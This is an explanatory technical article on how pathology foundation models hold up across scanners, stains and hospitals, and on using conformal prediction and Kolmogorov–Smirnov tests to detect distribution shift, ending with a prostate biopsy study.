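*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) used PLISM to test seven foundation models. In each trial, a model had to match a small tile of tissue from one image to the one tile among 256 candidates that showed the same spot under another scanner or stain. A random guess would succeed in 0.4% of trials. As released, the models found the right tile in 75 to 98% of trials across scanners and 56 to 83% across stains. Every model did worse across stains, by 15 to 19 percentage points.

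This suggests that staining disturbs embeddings more than scanning does, though the comparison isn't quite fair. Two scans of a slide show exactly the same cells, whereas two serial sections show the same glands and layers but not always the same nuclei. Serial sections are also hard to align, and the median misalignment in the original dataset was 43 µm, about the width of five nuclei. The retrieval test used a realigned version, but realignment can't correct for nuclei that are missing from one section.

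Two neighbouring sections with the same stain would be a good control, but PLISM has only one section per stain. Results after fine-tuning on other PLISM combinations indirectly suggest that the missing cells matter, since the models matched at least 99% of tiles across scanners but still only 88 to 93% across stains. The extreme recipes probably also lowered the original figures, because the 41 combinations tested included both overnight stains.

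However, PLISM understates the effect a change of laboratory can have, because it varies only the stain. Fixation and section thickness also differ between laboratories.

### Does the embedding reflect the diagnosis or the hospital?

An embedding can carry information about both the tissue and the hospital. For diagnosis, it matters which of these determines how similar two images' embeddings are, and the robustness index measures this. For each image patch, it finds the k patches with the most similar embeddings and checks whether each has the same diagnosis and whether it comes from the same hospital.

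In an invented example, a tumour patch from hospital A has these ten nearest neighbours:

| Neighbour | Number | Role in the index |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour, hospital A | 4 | None: diagnosis or hospital could explain the similarity |
| Tumour, hospital B | 3 | Evidence that diagnosis dominates |
| Benign, hospital A | 2 | Evidence that hospital dominates |
| Benign, hospital B | 1 | None: neither can explain the similarity |

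If SO is the number of neighbours with the same diagnosis from another hospital, and OS the number with another diagnosis from the same hospital, then

robustness index = SO / (SO + OS) = 3 / (3 + 2) = 0.6

For a whole dataset, SO and OS are totals over all patches. An index of 1 means that every informative neighbour shares the patch's diagnosis but comes from a different hospital, and 0 means that every one comes from the same hospital but has a different diagnosis.

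The neutral value depends on the number of diagnoses and hospitals. With C diagnoses and H hospitals, all equally represented, neighbours picked at random would give an index of (H − 1)/(H + C − 2). That is 0.5 for a dataset with two diagnoses and two hospitals, but 0.29 for one with six diagnoses and three hospitals, so a score of 0.5 is better in the second dataset than in the first.

#### The first ten models

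*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, January 2025) introduced the index with a different formula. It divided the number of neighbours with the same diagnosis by the number from the same hospital, which gives 7/6, or about 1.17, in the example above. A value above 1 means that more neighbours share the diagnosis than share the hospital.

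"Current Pathology Foundation Models Are Unrobust to Medical Center Differences" tested ten foundation models on 2,000 patches of five cancer types from five contributors to The Cancer Genome Atlas. It scored each model on the 50 nearest neighbours of each patch in the model's embeddings. A score above 1 means that more neighbours shared the patch's cancer type than its contributor. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, with 1.2, and Phikon-v2 scored lowest, with 0.74. A simple classifier trained on the embeddings identified a patch's contributor with 93 to 99% accuracy, but its cancer type with only 69 to 83%.

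De Jong and colleagues also traced how the source of a patch led to errors. They used breast and colon cancers, which all five sources had supplied. They classified each patch by a vote of its nearest neighbours, then examined the neighbours of the wrong class. If the source made no difference, about one fifth of these misleading neighbours would come from the same source as the patch. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from the same source.

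*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias* notes that The Cancer Genome Atlas digitized its slides in a centralized programme. If so, much of the signature in these images probably comes from tissue preparation and staining rather than from the scanner.

#### PathoROB

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues extended the work to 20 models in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026) and released a public benchmark, PathoROB. It covers 28 classes of tissue or tumour from 34 medical centres, with images from collections of lymph nodes, oesophageal tissue and several cancers. Its index uses the SO/(SO + OS) formula. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) lists surgical technique, staining, scanners and laboratory protocols among the differences between the centres, so you can't tell from a low score which of them is responsible.

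All 20 models had robustness deficits, some much larger than others. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that took part in the study, reports that the hospital could be identified from the embeddings with 88 to 98% accuracy. The best performers were larger models trained on more varied data and models trained on images with text. The company Aignostics, which also took part, develops foundation models and uses PathoROB to promote a newer one, so independent replication is valuable.

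Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) tested 20 models in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*. They classified patches of lymph-node images from two hospitals by their nearest neighbours and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class. It was 93 to 99% for telling tumour from normal tissue and 91 to 100% for telling the hospitals apart. All the models had encoded both tissue type and hospital, yet their robustness index ranged from 0.01 for Phikon to 0.84 for GenBio-PathFM.

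Grisi and colleagues also found a weakness in the index. Depending on the model, only 10 to 46% of the lymph-node patches had any informative neighbour among their 11 nearest. The other patches did not count at all, so the scores of two models may describe different patches. Their alternative compares average distances to the five nearest neighbours of each informative kind, however far away these are:

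margin = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO)

A positive margin means that a patch is closer to the same diagnosis from another hospital than to a different diagnosis from its own hospital. This new measure ranked the models in almost the same order as the index, and it also gave a value for every patch. Even in the best model, 9% of the lymph-node patches had a margin of zero or less, and in the worst model 99% did.

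#### Matching tissue is a different skill

A model that recognizes the same tissue under another scanner doesn't necessarily have a high robustness index. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias* reports both for the seven models before any fine-tuning, with the index averaged over three PathoROB datasets:

| Model | Correct tile across scanners | Correct tile across stains | Robustness index |
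|---|---|---|---|
| H-optimus-0 | 98% | 83% | 0.80 |
| UNI2-h | 94% | 76% | 0.76 |
| OpenMidnight 1.1 | 87% | 68% | 0.60 |
| Phikon-v2 | 86% | 70% | 0.47 |
| Virchow2 | 85% | 70% | 0.86 |
| Virchow | 76% | 60% | 0.82 |
| Midnight-12k | 75% | 56% | 0.76 |

Phikon-v2 and Virchow2 matched tiles equally well but have very different robustness indices. One likely reason is that all the candidates in a retrieval trial share a scanner and stain. If the new scanner shifts all their embeddings in the same direction, the correct tile can still be the nearest. The robustness index ranks images from different hospitals together, so the same shift can bring images with a different diagnosis closer.

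#### A signature finer than the hospital

Part of what looks like a hospital signature may belong to the individual slide. In *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, Ebbert and Della Corte (2025) tested seven foundation models on nine prostate slides from nine patients at a single hospital. The models' embeddings could be used to identify which slide a patch came from with 81 to 90% accuracy, compared with 11% by guessing. A classifier of Gleason patterns was 20 to 27 percentage points less accurate on slides absent from its training data.

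These figures are rough because they come from only nine slides. Each patient's tissue also has real biological features, so a model that recognizes a slide isn't necessarily responding to an artefact. Still, the result means that a study can exaggerate the hospital's influence if it trains and tests a classifier on patches from the same slide. Grisi and colleagues guarded against this by excluding neighbours from the same slide.

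### What if most of the cancers come from one hospital?

A hospital signature is most dangerous when it helps to predict the diagnosis in the training data. If a specialist centre contributes mostly cancers and a general hospital mostly benign tissue, a classifier can reach high accuracy partly by recognizing the hospital. Accuracy on a test set with the same imbalance will then overstate how well the classifier can diagnose cancer from the tissue itself.

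Kömen and colleagues tested the danger by changing the mix of training images step by step, and Grisi and colleagues repeated the experiment. The number of images, the share of each diagnosis and the share of each hospital stayed the same. Only the correlation between diagnosis and hospital changed. With 400 slides, the mix could look like this:

| Correlation | Cancer, hospital A | Benign, hospital A | Cancer, hospital B | Benign, hospital B |
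|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 150 | 50 | 50 | 150 |
| 1 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |

The test images were balanced, so relying on the hospital could only worsen a model's performance. BIFOLD describes a case in which a model confidently classified a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital that the model had associated with healthy tissue.

Grisi and colleagues also ran the experiment on prostate biopsies from Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands and Karolinska Institutet in Sweden, using four foundation models that turn a whole slide into one embedding. They measured the loss as a share of the accuracy above guessing, averaged over all the correlations from 0 to 1. On biopsies from the two training hospitals, the loss was 6.5% for MOOZY, 7.8% for PRISM, 18.9% for TITAN and 24.5% for Prov-GigaPath. A classifier with a balanced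 accuracy of 90% is 40 percentage points above guessing, so a loss of 24.5% would lower its balanced accuracy by about ten points.

The embeddings partly predicted this loss of accuracy. In the patch-level datasets, models with higher typical margins lost less accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 at the training hospitals. The correlations were weaker, at 0.64 to 0.85, at hospitals absent from the training data. Accuracy at those hospitals also depends on how well a classifier generalizes to an unfamiliar hospital, whether or not it has learned a shortcut.

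### Prostate grading in another country

The Radboud and Karolinska biopsies come from PANDA, a public collection of 10,616 prostate biopsy images. In *Evaluating Computational Pathology Foundation Models for Prostate Cancer Grading under Distribution Shifts*, Gustafsson and Rantalainen (2024) used PANDA to measure how well a model trained to grade biopsies from one site grades those from the other. They tested 11 pathology foundation models and a network trained on ordinary photographs. On top of each, they built three classifiers to predict the ISUP grade, with 0 for a benign biopsy.

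The measure of agreement with the reference grades was a kappa that weights each error by the square of its size, so mistaking grade 1 for grade 4 counts nine times as much as mistaking it for grade 2. With the foundation model UNI and the strongest type of classifier tested, kappa was 0.888 when the training and test data both included the two sites. When the classifier learned only from Radboud biopsies and graded Karolinska biopsies, kappa fell to 0.247 and varied widely across ten repetitions (standard deviation 0.138). Kappa also fell substantially for all the other models.

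The two sites have different mixes of grades as well as different-looking images. To keep these apart, Gustafsson and Rantalainen compared three situations:

| Training data | Test data | Change in grade mix? | Fall in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radboud | Karolinska | Yes | Large |
| Radboud, equal numbers of each grade | Karolinska, equal numbers of each grade | No | Slightly smaller, still large |
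| Radboud, mix skewed towards one end of the scale | Radboud, mix skewed towards the other end | Yes | Small for the two trainable classifiers |

A change in grade mix alone had little effect on performance, and removing that change from the comparison between sites didn't help much. Gustafsson and Rantalainen conclude that the main problem is the appearance of the images. Their experiment supports this but doesn't quite prove it, because the two sites could grade the same biopsy differently even with equal numbers of each grade. Such differences are unlikely to explain most of the fall in performance, though, because the pathologists in the prostate validation study with three scanners agreed with one another far more closely than the model did with the Karolinska grades.

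The embeddings also suggest that image appearance contributed to the drop in performance. In two-dimensional plots, biopsies from the two sites formed separate clusters with every model. The Karolinska cluster split into two, probably because the site used more than one scanner. Benign, lower-grade and higher-grade biopsies overlapped much more. Performance also fell with a classifier that only looks up the nearest training examples, so overfitting by a trained classifier can't fully explain the drop.

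Models that were steady across scanners were not always steady across sites. CONCH was among the steadiest models in Thiringer and colleagues' comparison of scanners, but it had some of the weakest results on the shift between Radboud and Karolinska. Its successor, CONCHv1.5, was among the best on both tests. H0-mini, designed for robustness, had no clear advantage over the larger model it was distilled from.

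These results are for classifiers trained on data from one site. Adding more Radboud biopsies to the training data improved grading at Radboud but not at Karolinska. When the researchers instead replaced part of the training data with Karolinska biopsies, performance at Karolinska quickly approached that of a classifier trained only on Karolinska biopsies.

*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models* reports more optimistic results. The study tested seven AI models on soft-tissue tumours in controlled staining and scanning experiments and found "encouraging robustness", especially in UNI-v2, Virchow and TITAN. Here too, the models did particularly well when the training data included a small number of slides with varied stains.

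## How does conformal prediction test whether a model's predictions are still valid?

The comparisons of scanners and hospitals above used hundreds of slides with known diagnoses, or slides scanned several times. A laboratory that has just changed its scanner usually has neither, but it does have a few new diagnoses each day and a record of how the model scored older cases. Conformal prediction compares each new case with that record. If nothing relevant has changed, the results follow a distribution known in advance, for any model and any disease. A clear departure from that distribution is evidence of a shift.

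### From a probability to a set of labels

The most widely used form is split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos and Bates (2022) explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. The developer keeps some labelled cases out of training to form a calibration set. Each calibration case gets a nonconformity score, which measures how badly the case and its label fit what the model has learned. A simple choice is one minus the probability the model assigned to the correct label. For a biopsy that contains cancer, the score is 0.05 if the model put the probability of cancer at 0.95, and 0.60 if the model put it at 0.40.

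Suppose the calibration set holds nine biopsies with cancer and nine benign ones, with these invented scores:

| True label | Nonconformity scores |
|---|---|
| Cancer | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30, 0.60 |
| Benign | 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.07, 0.09, 0.12, 0.25, 0.45 |

The model now gives a new biopsy a cancer probability of 0.80. Nobody knows the diagnosis yet, so the software tries out both labels and computes a conformal p-value for each:

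p(y) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large) / (n + 1)

Here y is the proposed label, n is the number of calibration cases, and the added 1 counts the new biopsy. With the label "cancer", the new biopsy scores 1 − 0.80 = 0.20. Two of the nine cancers score at least that much (0.30 and 0.60), so p = 3/10 = 0.3. With the label "benign", it scores 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. No benign calibration case scores that high, so p = 1/10 = 0.1.

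The p-value of 0.3 means that three in ten cancers, counting the new biopsy as one of them, fit the model at least as badly as the new biopsy does. The p-values for cancer and benign tissue are not the probabilities of each diagnosis, and they need not add up to 1.

The prediction set contains every label whose p-value exceeds the tolerated error rate. At 90% confidence the tolerated rate is 0.1. Cancer passes with 0.3, while benign, at exactly 0.1, does not. Other confidence levels give different sets for the same biopsy:

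| Confidence | Tolerated error rate | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | Benign and cancer |
| 90% | 0.10 | Cancer |
| 70% | 0.30 | Empty |

A laboratory can use a set with one label as an answer. A set with both labels means that the model cannot tell them apart at the chosen confidence, so a pathologist should review the case. An empty set means that neither label fits well enough. According to Olsson and colleagues, this typically happens when a case is very different from the training data, but the table shows that a low confidence level can also produce an empty set for an ordinary biopsy.

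A more serious problem is that, with two diagnoses and this simple score, a strange image may never produce an empty set at high confidence. The two probabilities add up to 1, so an image that fits cancer badly must fit benign well. At 90% confidence in the example, the set includes cancer if the model's cancer probability is at least 0.40, and benign if it is at most 0.45. Every possible image therefore gets at least one label, even if it shows no tissue. Even the rare tissue types that Olsson and colleagues tested gave no empty sets for cancer detection.

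The size of the calibration set also limits the confidence a user can ask for, because the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). With nine cases per label that is 0.1, so above 90% confidence every set contains both labels and is useless. Olsson and colleagues had 366 cancers and 471 benign biopsies for calibration, which makes the smallest p-values 0.0027 and 0.0021. They detected cancer at 99.9% confidence, where a label drops out only if its p-value is 0.001 or less, so no label could have dropped out under this formula. But they describe the p-value as the proportion of cases with more extreme scores, apparently without the added 1, and this proportion can be zero. Even without any shift, about one new cancer in 367 would score worse than all 366 calibration cancers, so the calibration set can support an error rate of about 0.3% for cancers, not 0.1%.

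### Why the p-values of true labels should be evenly spread

We can rank the nine calibration cancers and one new cancer by score. If the ten cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival was equally likely, the new cancer is equally likely to take any of the ten places. Its p-value for the label "cancer" is then equally likely to be 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 1.

A prediction set misses the true label exactly when that label's p-value is at or below the tolerated error rate. This happens for 10% of new cases at a tolerated rate of 0.1, and for 30% at 0.3. This match between the tolerated and actual error rates is called validity. Gazin, Blanchard and Roquain (2023), in *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores*, give two conditions for it, that the scores are exchangeable and that no two are equal. The scores' distribution can have any shape. If some scores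 are equal, or if the tolerated rate falls between two possible p-values, the actual error rate may be lower than the tolerated rate but not higher. For example, with nine calibration cases and a tolerated rate of 0.25, the sets miss the true label 20% of the time.

The model doesn't have to be good either. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even random scores would give valid sets, though useless ones. A poor model produces large sets rather than excess errors. A conformal check therefore tests whether the true labels fit the model as well now as they did when the developer calibrated it, not whether the model is accurate.

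Exchangeability can fail even when the scanner and stain stay the same. Cores from the same man share fixation and staining, and often a tumour, so their scores tend to be similar. For example, the 837 calibration biopsies used by Olsson and colleagues came from 123 men.

### Plotting observed against tolerated error

To see whether the sets are still valid, a laboratory can collect diagnoses for some new cases and compute the p-value of each true label. It then picks a tolerated error rate, counts how many prediction sets miss the true label, and repeats this for every rate from 0 to 1. Suppose ten biopsies from a new laboratory have these p-values for their true labels, again invented:

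0.02, 0.04, 0.07, 0.11, 0.15, 0.20, 0.24, 0.29, 0.55, 0.81

| Tolerated error rate | Sets that miss the true label | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 of 10 | 0.2 |
| 0.10 | 3 of 10 | 0.3 |
| 0.20 | 6 of 10 | 0.6 |
| 0.30 | 8 of 10 | 0.8 |
| 0.60 | 9 of 10 | 0.9 |

Olsson and colleagues drew this plot for four of their test sets, with the tolerated rate on the horizontal axis and the observed rate on the vertical. If the predictions are valid, the points lie close to the diagonal. In the example, they lie far above it.

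The plotted curve is nothing other than the cumulative curve of the true-label p-values, as Gazin (2024), in *Asymptotics for conformal inference*, notes. At each tolerated rate t, its height is the share of p-values at or below t. After a shift, the curve settles somewhere other than the diagonal as the two samples grow, and Gazin gives the new position:

G(t) = 1 − F_new(F_cal⁻¹(1 − t))

F_cal and F_new are the cumulative distributions of the true-label scores in the calibration cases and the new cases. G(0.3) is the share of new cases that exceed the score exceeded by 30% of calibration cases. If that share is 80%, the curve passes through (0.3, 0.8).

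A curve below the diagonal also indicates a shift, but one that makes the prediction sets miss the correct label less often than the user's chosen error rate allows. This can happen if a new scanner shows nuclei more sharply and the model then gives the correct label a higher probability.

### Comparing cancers with cancers

The example tested the label "cancer" against calibration cancers, and the label "benign" against benign biopsies. This is the class-wise version of the method, also known as Mondrian conformal prediction, which Olsson and colleagues used. The basic version compares every new case with the whole calibration set.

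The difference matters when the share of cancers changes. Suppose a basic predictor with a tolerated error rate of 10% misses the true label in 5% of benign biopsies and 15% of biopsies with cancer. If half of the calibration biopsies are benign, the overall error rate is 10%, which matches the tolerated rate. In a clinic where 80% of biopsies contain cancer, the same predictor misses 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 15% = 13%, even though benign tissue and cancer look the same as before. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) warns that a change in the mix of labels breaks the ordinary guarantee, and that users easily overlook this.

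A class-wise predictor misses 10% of benign biopsies and 10% of cancers, so it also misses 10% of any mixture of the two. More generally, if each class still looks the same, a new biopsy is exchangeable with the calibration biopsies of its class. True-label p-values are then evenly spread within each class, and so they are evenly spread in any mixture of the classes. Prevalence shift alone therefore leaves the plot on the diagonal, and an alarm from a class-wise predictor suggests a different cause. This is useful in prostate pathology, where the share of benign cores varies widely between hospitals.

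The protection covers only the classes that the predictor distinguishes. If a hospital sees more small, low-grade cancers, the mix of cases within the "cancer" class changes, and a predictor calibrated on benign against cancer can raise an alarm. Calibrating each grade separately would prevent this but would leave few cases per grade. Olsson and colleagues had only 24 calibration biopsies of ISUP grade 5, so the smallest possible p-value for that grade would be 1/25, or 0.04, and every prediction set at 99% confidence would include it.

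### When is the curve too far from the diagonal?

With only ten cases, even a valid predictor gives a ragged curve. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the cumulative curve for the new cases with the one for the calibration cases, which follows the diagonal by construction. It measures the largest vertical gap between the two curves and compares it with the gap expected by chance.

In the example, eight of the ten p-values are at or below 0.3. The curve has therefore reached 0.8 where the diagonal is at 0.3, and the largest gap must be at least 0.5. Whether this is too much depends on both sample sizes. Gazin shows that without a shift, the largest gap times the square root of nm/(n + m) approaches a known distribution, the Kolmogorov distribution, as the samples grow. Here n is the number of calibration cases and m the number of new ones. Only 5% of that distribution lies above 1.36, so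 the limit for ten new cases and 837 calibration cases is

1.36 / √(837 × 10 / 847) = 1.36 / √9.88 ≈ 0.43

A gap of 0.5 exceeds the limit, so the test raises an alarm. The formula is an approximation for large samples, but the limit in exact tables for ten cases against a known curve is about 0.41, which the gap also exceeds. Without a shift, a gap of 0.5 or more would occur in about one in a hundred such samples.

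The Kolmogorov–Smirnov limit applies to the largest gap anywhere on the curve, so it allows for the gap being picked out after seeing the data. A simpler calculation does not. If ten p-values are evenly spread, the chance that eight or more fall at or below 0.3 is about 0.16%, which looks even more convincing than the test result. But this figure overstates the evidence if 0.3 was chosen after seeing the data because it was the most striking point on the curve.

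An alarm does not identify the cause of the shift, and a two-sided test also responds when the model has improved. The test is weak at the left edge of the plot, where laboratories would use the predictor. If the share of missed labels at 99% confidence rose from 1% to 5%, errors would increase fivefold, but the gap at that point would be only 0.04. How large a shift must be for ten or fifty cases to reveal it reliably is a separate question of statistical power.

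### One calibration set, many p-values

The p-values of the new cases are not independent, because the software compares all of them with the same calibration set. If that set happens to contain few difficult cases, every new case looks strange by comparison and all the p-values are too low. In the worked example, removing the two cancers with scores of 0.30 and 0.60 would lower the p-value of the new biopsy from 0.3 to 1/8, and would also lower the p-value of the next biopsy with a middling score.

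Gazin and colleagues describe the dependence between the p-values exactly, as draws from an urn. With n calibration cases, the urn starts with n + 1 balls, each a different colour that stands for one possible p-value. After each draw, the ball goes back with another of the same colour. With nine calibration cases, the first p-value is equally likely to take any of ten values. The second takes the same value as the first with probability 2/11, and each of the other values with probability 1/11.

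The correlation between any two p-values is small. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, calculate it as 1/(n + 2) for n calibration cases, which is 0.09 with nine cases and about 0.001 with 837. But its effect grows as new cases accumulate. The paper illustrates this with Fisher's test, a common way to combine p-values that assumes they are independent. The test adds up their logarithms and raises an alarm if the total is too extreme. With three times as many new cases as calibration cases, it raises a false alarm 20.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%. That rate is an average over all possible calibration sets, and for the worst tenth of them it is at least 71.7%.

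The Kolmogorov–Smirnov limit above takes care of the problem, because nm/(n + m) counts the calibration cases as a sample with its own random error. The consequences for a set of 837 are easy to work out:

| New cases | Effective sample size, nm/(n + m) | Limit for the largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 89 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 456 | 0.06 |
| Unlimited | 837 | 0.05 |

The shared calibration set adds little uncertainty when there are ten new cases, but it becomes the main source of uncertainty when there are thousands. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) demonstrates this with 100 calibration cases. The curve for the new cases does not settle on the diagonal, however many arrive. A laboratory that treated the diagonal as exact would eventually get an alarm caused by the quirks of its own calibration set.

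### Flagging a case is not the same as testing validity

A laboratory can use conformal prediction on a single biopsy as soon as the scan is ready, without needing a diagnosis. The software computes a p-value for each of the two possible labels and forms a set of the labels whose p-values exceed a chosen threshold. If the set contains both labels or neither, the software refers the case to a pathologist.

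The validity plot and the alarm require the p-value of the true label, so checking ten new observations takes ten reference diagnoses. Pathologists who still read every core already produce these diagnoses, but if the model is meant to spare them that reading, they have to read some cores just for the check.

Those cores must also be a representative sample. If pathologists read only the cases that the predictor flagged because both labels were in the set, the correct diagnosis will always be in the set, and the observed error rate at that confidence level will be zero. It would stay at zero even if a new scanner had made the predictor much worse, so checking only flagged cases can't detect the change at that level.

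The prediction sets themselves also don't reliably reveal a shift. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models that predict chronic kidney disease on a patient population very different from the one used for calibration. The sets should have contained the true label for 90% of patients, but did so for only 22 to 25%. One of the models, a logistic regression, gave almost every patient a set with only one label, which looked decisive even though about three quarters of those labels were wrong. According to the study, such a collapse in coverage gives whoever runs the system an immediate signal of shift, but they can measure coverage only once they know the true diagnoses.

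Some conformal p-values need no labels. Bates and colleagues study scores that depend only on the input and measure how unusual it is. These p-values can show that an image differs from the calibration images, but not that the model's answer is more likely to be wrong.

### What the guarantee averages over

The 90% confidence of a prediction set is an average over cases, so the chance that a particular patient's diagnosis is in the set may be higher or lower. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of two groups that make up 90% and 10% of a population. A predictor whose sets always contain the true label in the large group and never in the small one still meets the 90% guarantee. In prostate pathology, the small group could be a rare type of cancer. No method can guarantee 90% for every individual input without further assumptions.

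The guarantee is also an average over calibration sets, and a given laboratory has only one. Angelopoulos and Bates report that with 1,000 calibration cases, the long-run share of prediction sets that contain the right label typically lies between 88 and 92%. With only nine cases and a tolerated error rate of 10%, the distribution they give implies a 13% chance that the long-run error rate exceeds 20%.

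Under distribution shift, even the average coverage guarantee no longer holds. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions* tested this on Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node images from several hospitals. The prediction sets met their coverage target on images like those used for calibration but missed it on images from a different source. They met the target again after recalibration with 1,000 of the new images.

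Average coverage can hide a shift that affects only a small share of cases. In an experiment in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026), 90% of the Camelyon17 test images came from the hospital that had supplied the training data and 10% came from another. All the methods tested reached the overall target of 90% coverage. They could have done so even if their sets missed the true label in 8% of images from the first hospital and 28% from the second, because the overall error rate would still be 10%. A laboratory that receives slides from several hospitals should therefore plot each hospital separately, although this leaves fewer cases in each plot.

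### Can weights restore the guarantee?

If the images have changed in a known way, one remedy is to give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new ones. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each case the weight

w(x) = probability density of x in the new setting / probability density of x in the old setting

and compare scores by total weight rather than by number:

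p(y) = (w of the new case + total w of calibration cases that score at least as high) / (w of the new case + total w of all calibration cases)

If every weight is 1, this is the original formula. Suppose pale slides have become more common, so each is given three times the weight of any other slide. The new biopsy is pale, and so were the two calibration cancers with scores of 0.30 and 0.60. The p-value for cancer rises from 0.3 to (3 + 6)/(3 + 13) = 0.56. A score of 0.20 no longer looks unusual, because pale cancers tended to score high in the old data too.

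Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, using prediction intervals instead of sets of labels. The intervals were meant to contain 90% of the true values. Without a shift, they contained 90.2% on average over 5,000 random splits of the data. When the researchers sampled the test cases unevenly to create a covariate shift, the intervals contained only 82.2%. With the correct weights, this rose to 90.8%.

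The results also varied more from one division to the next, because a few heavily weighted cases made up most of the comparison. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of calibration cases is (Σw)²/Σw². For the nine cancers in the example, this gives 13²/25, or about 7.

The researchers knew the correct weights in that experiment because they had created the shift. A pathology laboratory would have to estimate them from a large number of unlabelled images from both settings, and errors in the weights carry over to the prediction sets. In one of Gazin's simulations, an error of about 6% in the one number that determined the weights moved the error rate significantly away from its target.

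The method also requires overlap between the old and new data. Every kind of image the new laboratory produces must have had some chance of occurring in the old data, or there is no calibration case to give more weight to. Overlap may be slight in pathology, because it is easy to identify an image's hospital from its embedding. A few calibration cases may then receive almost all the weight.

Finally, the weights correct only for covariate shift. Weighting old cases by their appearance cannot account for pathologists who grade differently. If the curve stays off the diagonal after careful weighting, the cause may be poor weights, a change in diagnostic practice, or a loss of detail in the scans.

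## What did the prostate biopsy study find with 49, 10 and 12 observations?

Olsson and colleagues built a class-wise conformal predictor for slides from STHLM3, a prostate cancer screening trial of Stockholm men aged 50 to 69. They had 7,788 biopsies from 1,192 men, digitized on a Hamamatsu or an Aperio scanner. They trained the model on 6,951 biopsies from 1,069 men and used the other 837, from 123 men, for calibration.

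The model first uses thirty neural networks to classify each image patch as benign or malignant, and another thirty to detect Gleason patterns 3 to 5. All sixty were first trained to recognize ordinary photographs. Decision trees then turn a summary of the patch results into probabilities for the whole core, one for benign tissue and one for each ISUP grade. The conformal predictor uses only these probabilities.

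The researchers tested it on 3,059 biopsies from 676 men, in six sets:

| Test set | Biopsies | Benign | Difference from the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 794 | 55% | Other men only |
| Imagebase | 87 | 0% | Reference cases that 23 specialists graded |
| Scanner | 449 | 20% | Scanner |
| Karolinska University Hospital | 330 | 33% | Laboratory and scanner |
| Stavanger University Hospital | 1,220 | 71% | Laboratory, scanner and graders |
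| Rare tissue | 179 | 61% | Unusual cancers and benign tissue that resembles cancer |

### Fewer errors, but fewer answers

On the baseline set, the model alone was wrong about the presence of cancer in 14 of 794 cores. The conformal predictor, at 99.9% confidence, made one error, classifying a cancer as benign. It gave a correct single answer for 618 cores (78%) and flagged 175 (22%) for a pathologist because both labels remained possible. It flagged 28% of the benign cores and 14% of the cancers.

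The model alone had to answer every case, so the fall from 14 errors to one is not a gain in accuracy on the same task. Olsson and colleagues also compare the 0.1% error rate with a 2% rate reported for pathologists, who can't skip the hardest fifth of their cases either. Their simulation in which an expert reads the flagged cores is a fairer comparison. In it, the AUC rose from 99.7% for the model alone to 99.9% for the model and expert together.

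With two diagnoses, the predictor works as two thresholds on the model's cancer probability. If the p-values are simple proportions, as the paper describes them, the predictor rules out a label at 99.9% confidence only when that label fits the new core worse than it fits every calibration core of that class. The software then outputs "benign" only if the cancer probability is lower than that of all 366 calibration cancers, and "cancer" only if it is higher than that of all 471 benign calibration cores. Cores in the range between go to a pathologist. A single mislabelled or barely visible cancer in the calibration set could widen that range considerably.

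Even without a shift, these rules should produce about two errors in the baseline set, so finding one is unsurprising. One error is also consistent with a true error rate of up to about 0.7%, even if we treat all the cores as independent.

Grading was much more uncertain. Olsson and colleagues chose 67% confidence because the Imagebase panel had defined consensus as agreement by two thirds of its members. At that level, the predictor gave a correct single grade for 174 of the 354 baseline cancers (49%). Its prediction set missed the pathologist's grade in 98 cases and was empty in another 10, an error rate of 31% against a tolerated 33%. At 80% confidence, the error rate was 19% against a tolerated 20%. Validity therefore held for grades too, but at 80% confidence only 37% of the cancers got a correct single grade.

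On the Imagebase cores, prediction sets made at 67% confidence contained 65% of the specialists' individual votes, and those made at 80% confidence contained 83%. Sets with more than one grade typically contained two. The uncertainty in the sets thus roughly matched the disagreement among the specialists, which supports reading a set such as "grade 2 or 3" as real diagnostic doubt.

### What happened with unusual tissue?

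The model alone made 44 errors on the 179 rare-tissue cores (25%). For example, it classified 16 of 36 cores with adenosis as malignant. Adenosis is a benign crowding of small glands that pathologists can also mistake for cancer. The conformal predictor made three errors and flagged 143 cores (80%).

All 33 of the predictor's correct single answers were cancers. Of the 108 cores with benign mimics, it flagged 106 and called the other two cancer, although the model alone had classified 74 correctly. This may be acceptable to a laboratory, since a pathologist should see such tissue anyway, but the predictor saved no work on the benign cases.

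The guarantee also seems to have weakened. The predictor gave a single answer for only 36 cores, and three of those answers (8%) were wrong. If these cores had resembled the calibration cores of their class, the expected number of errors among all 179 would have been about 0.4.

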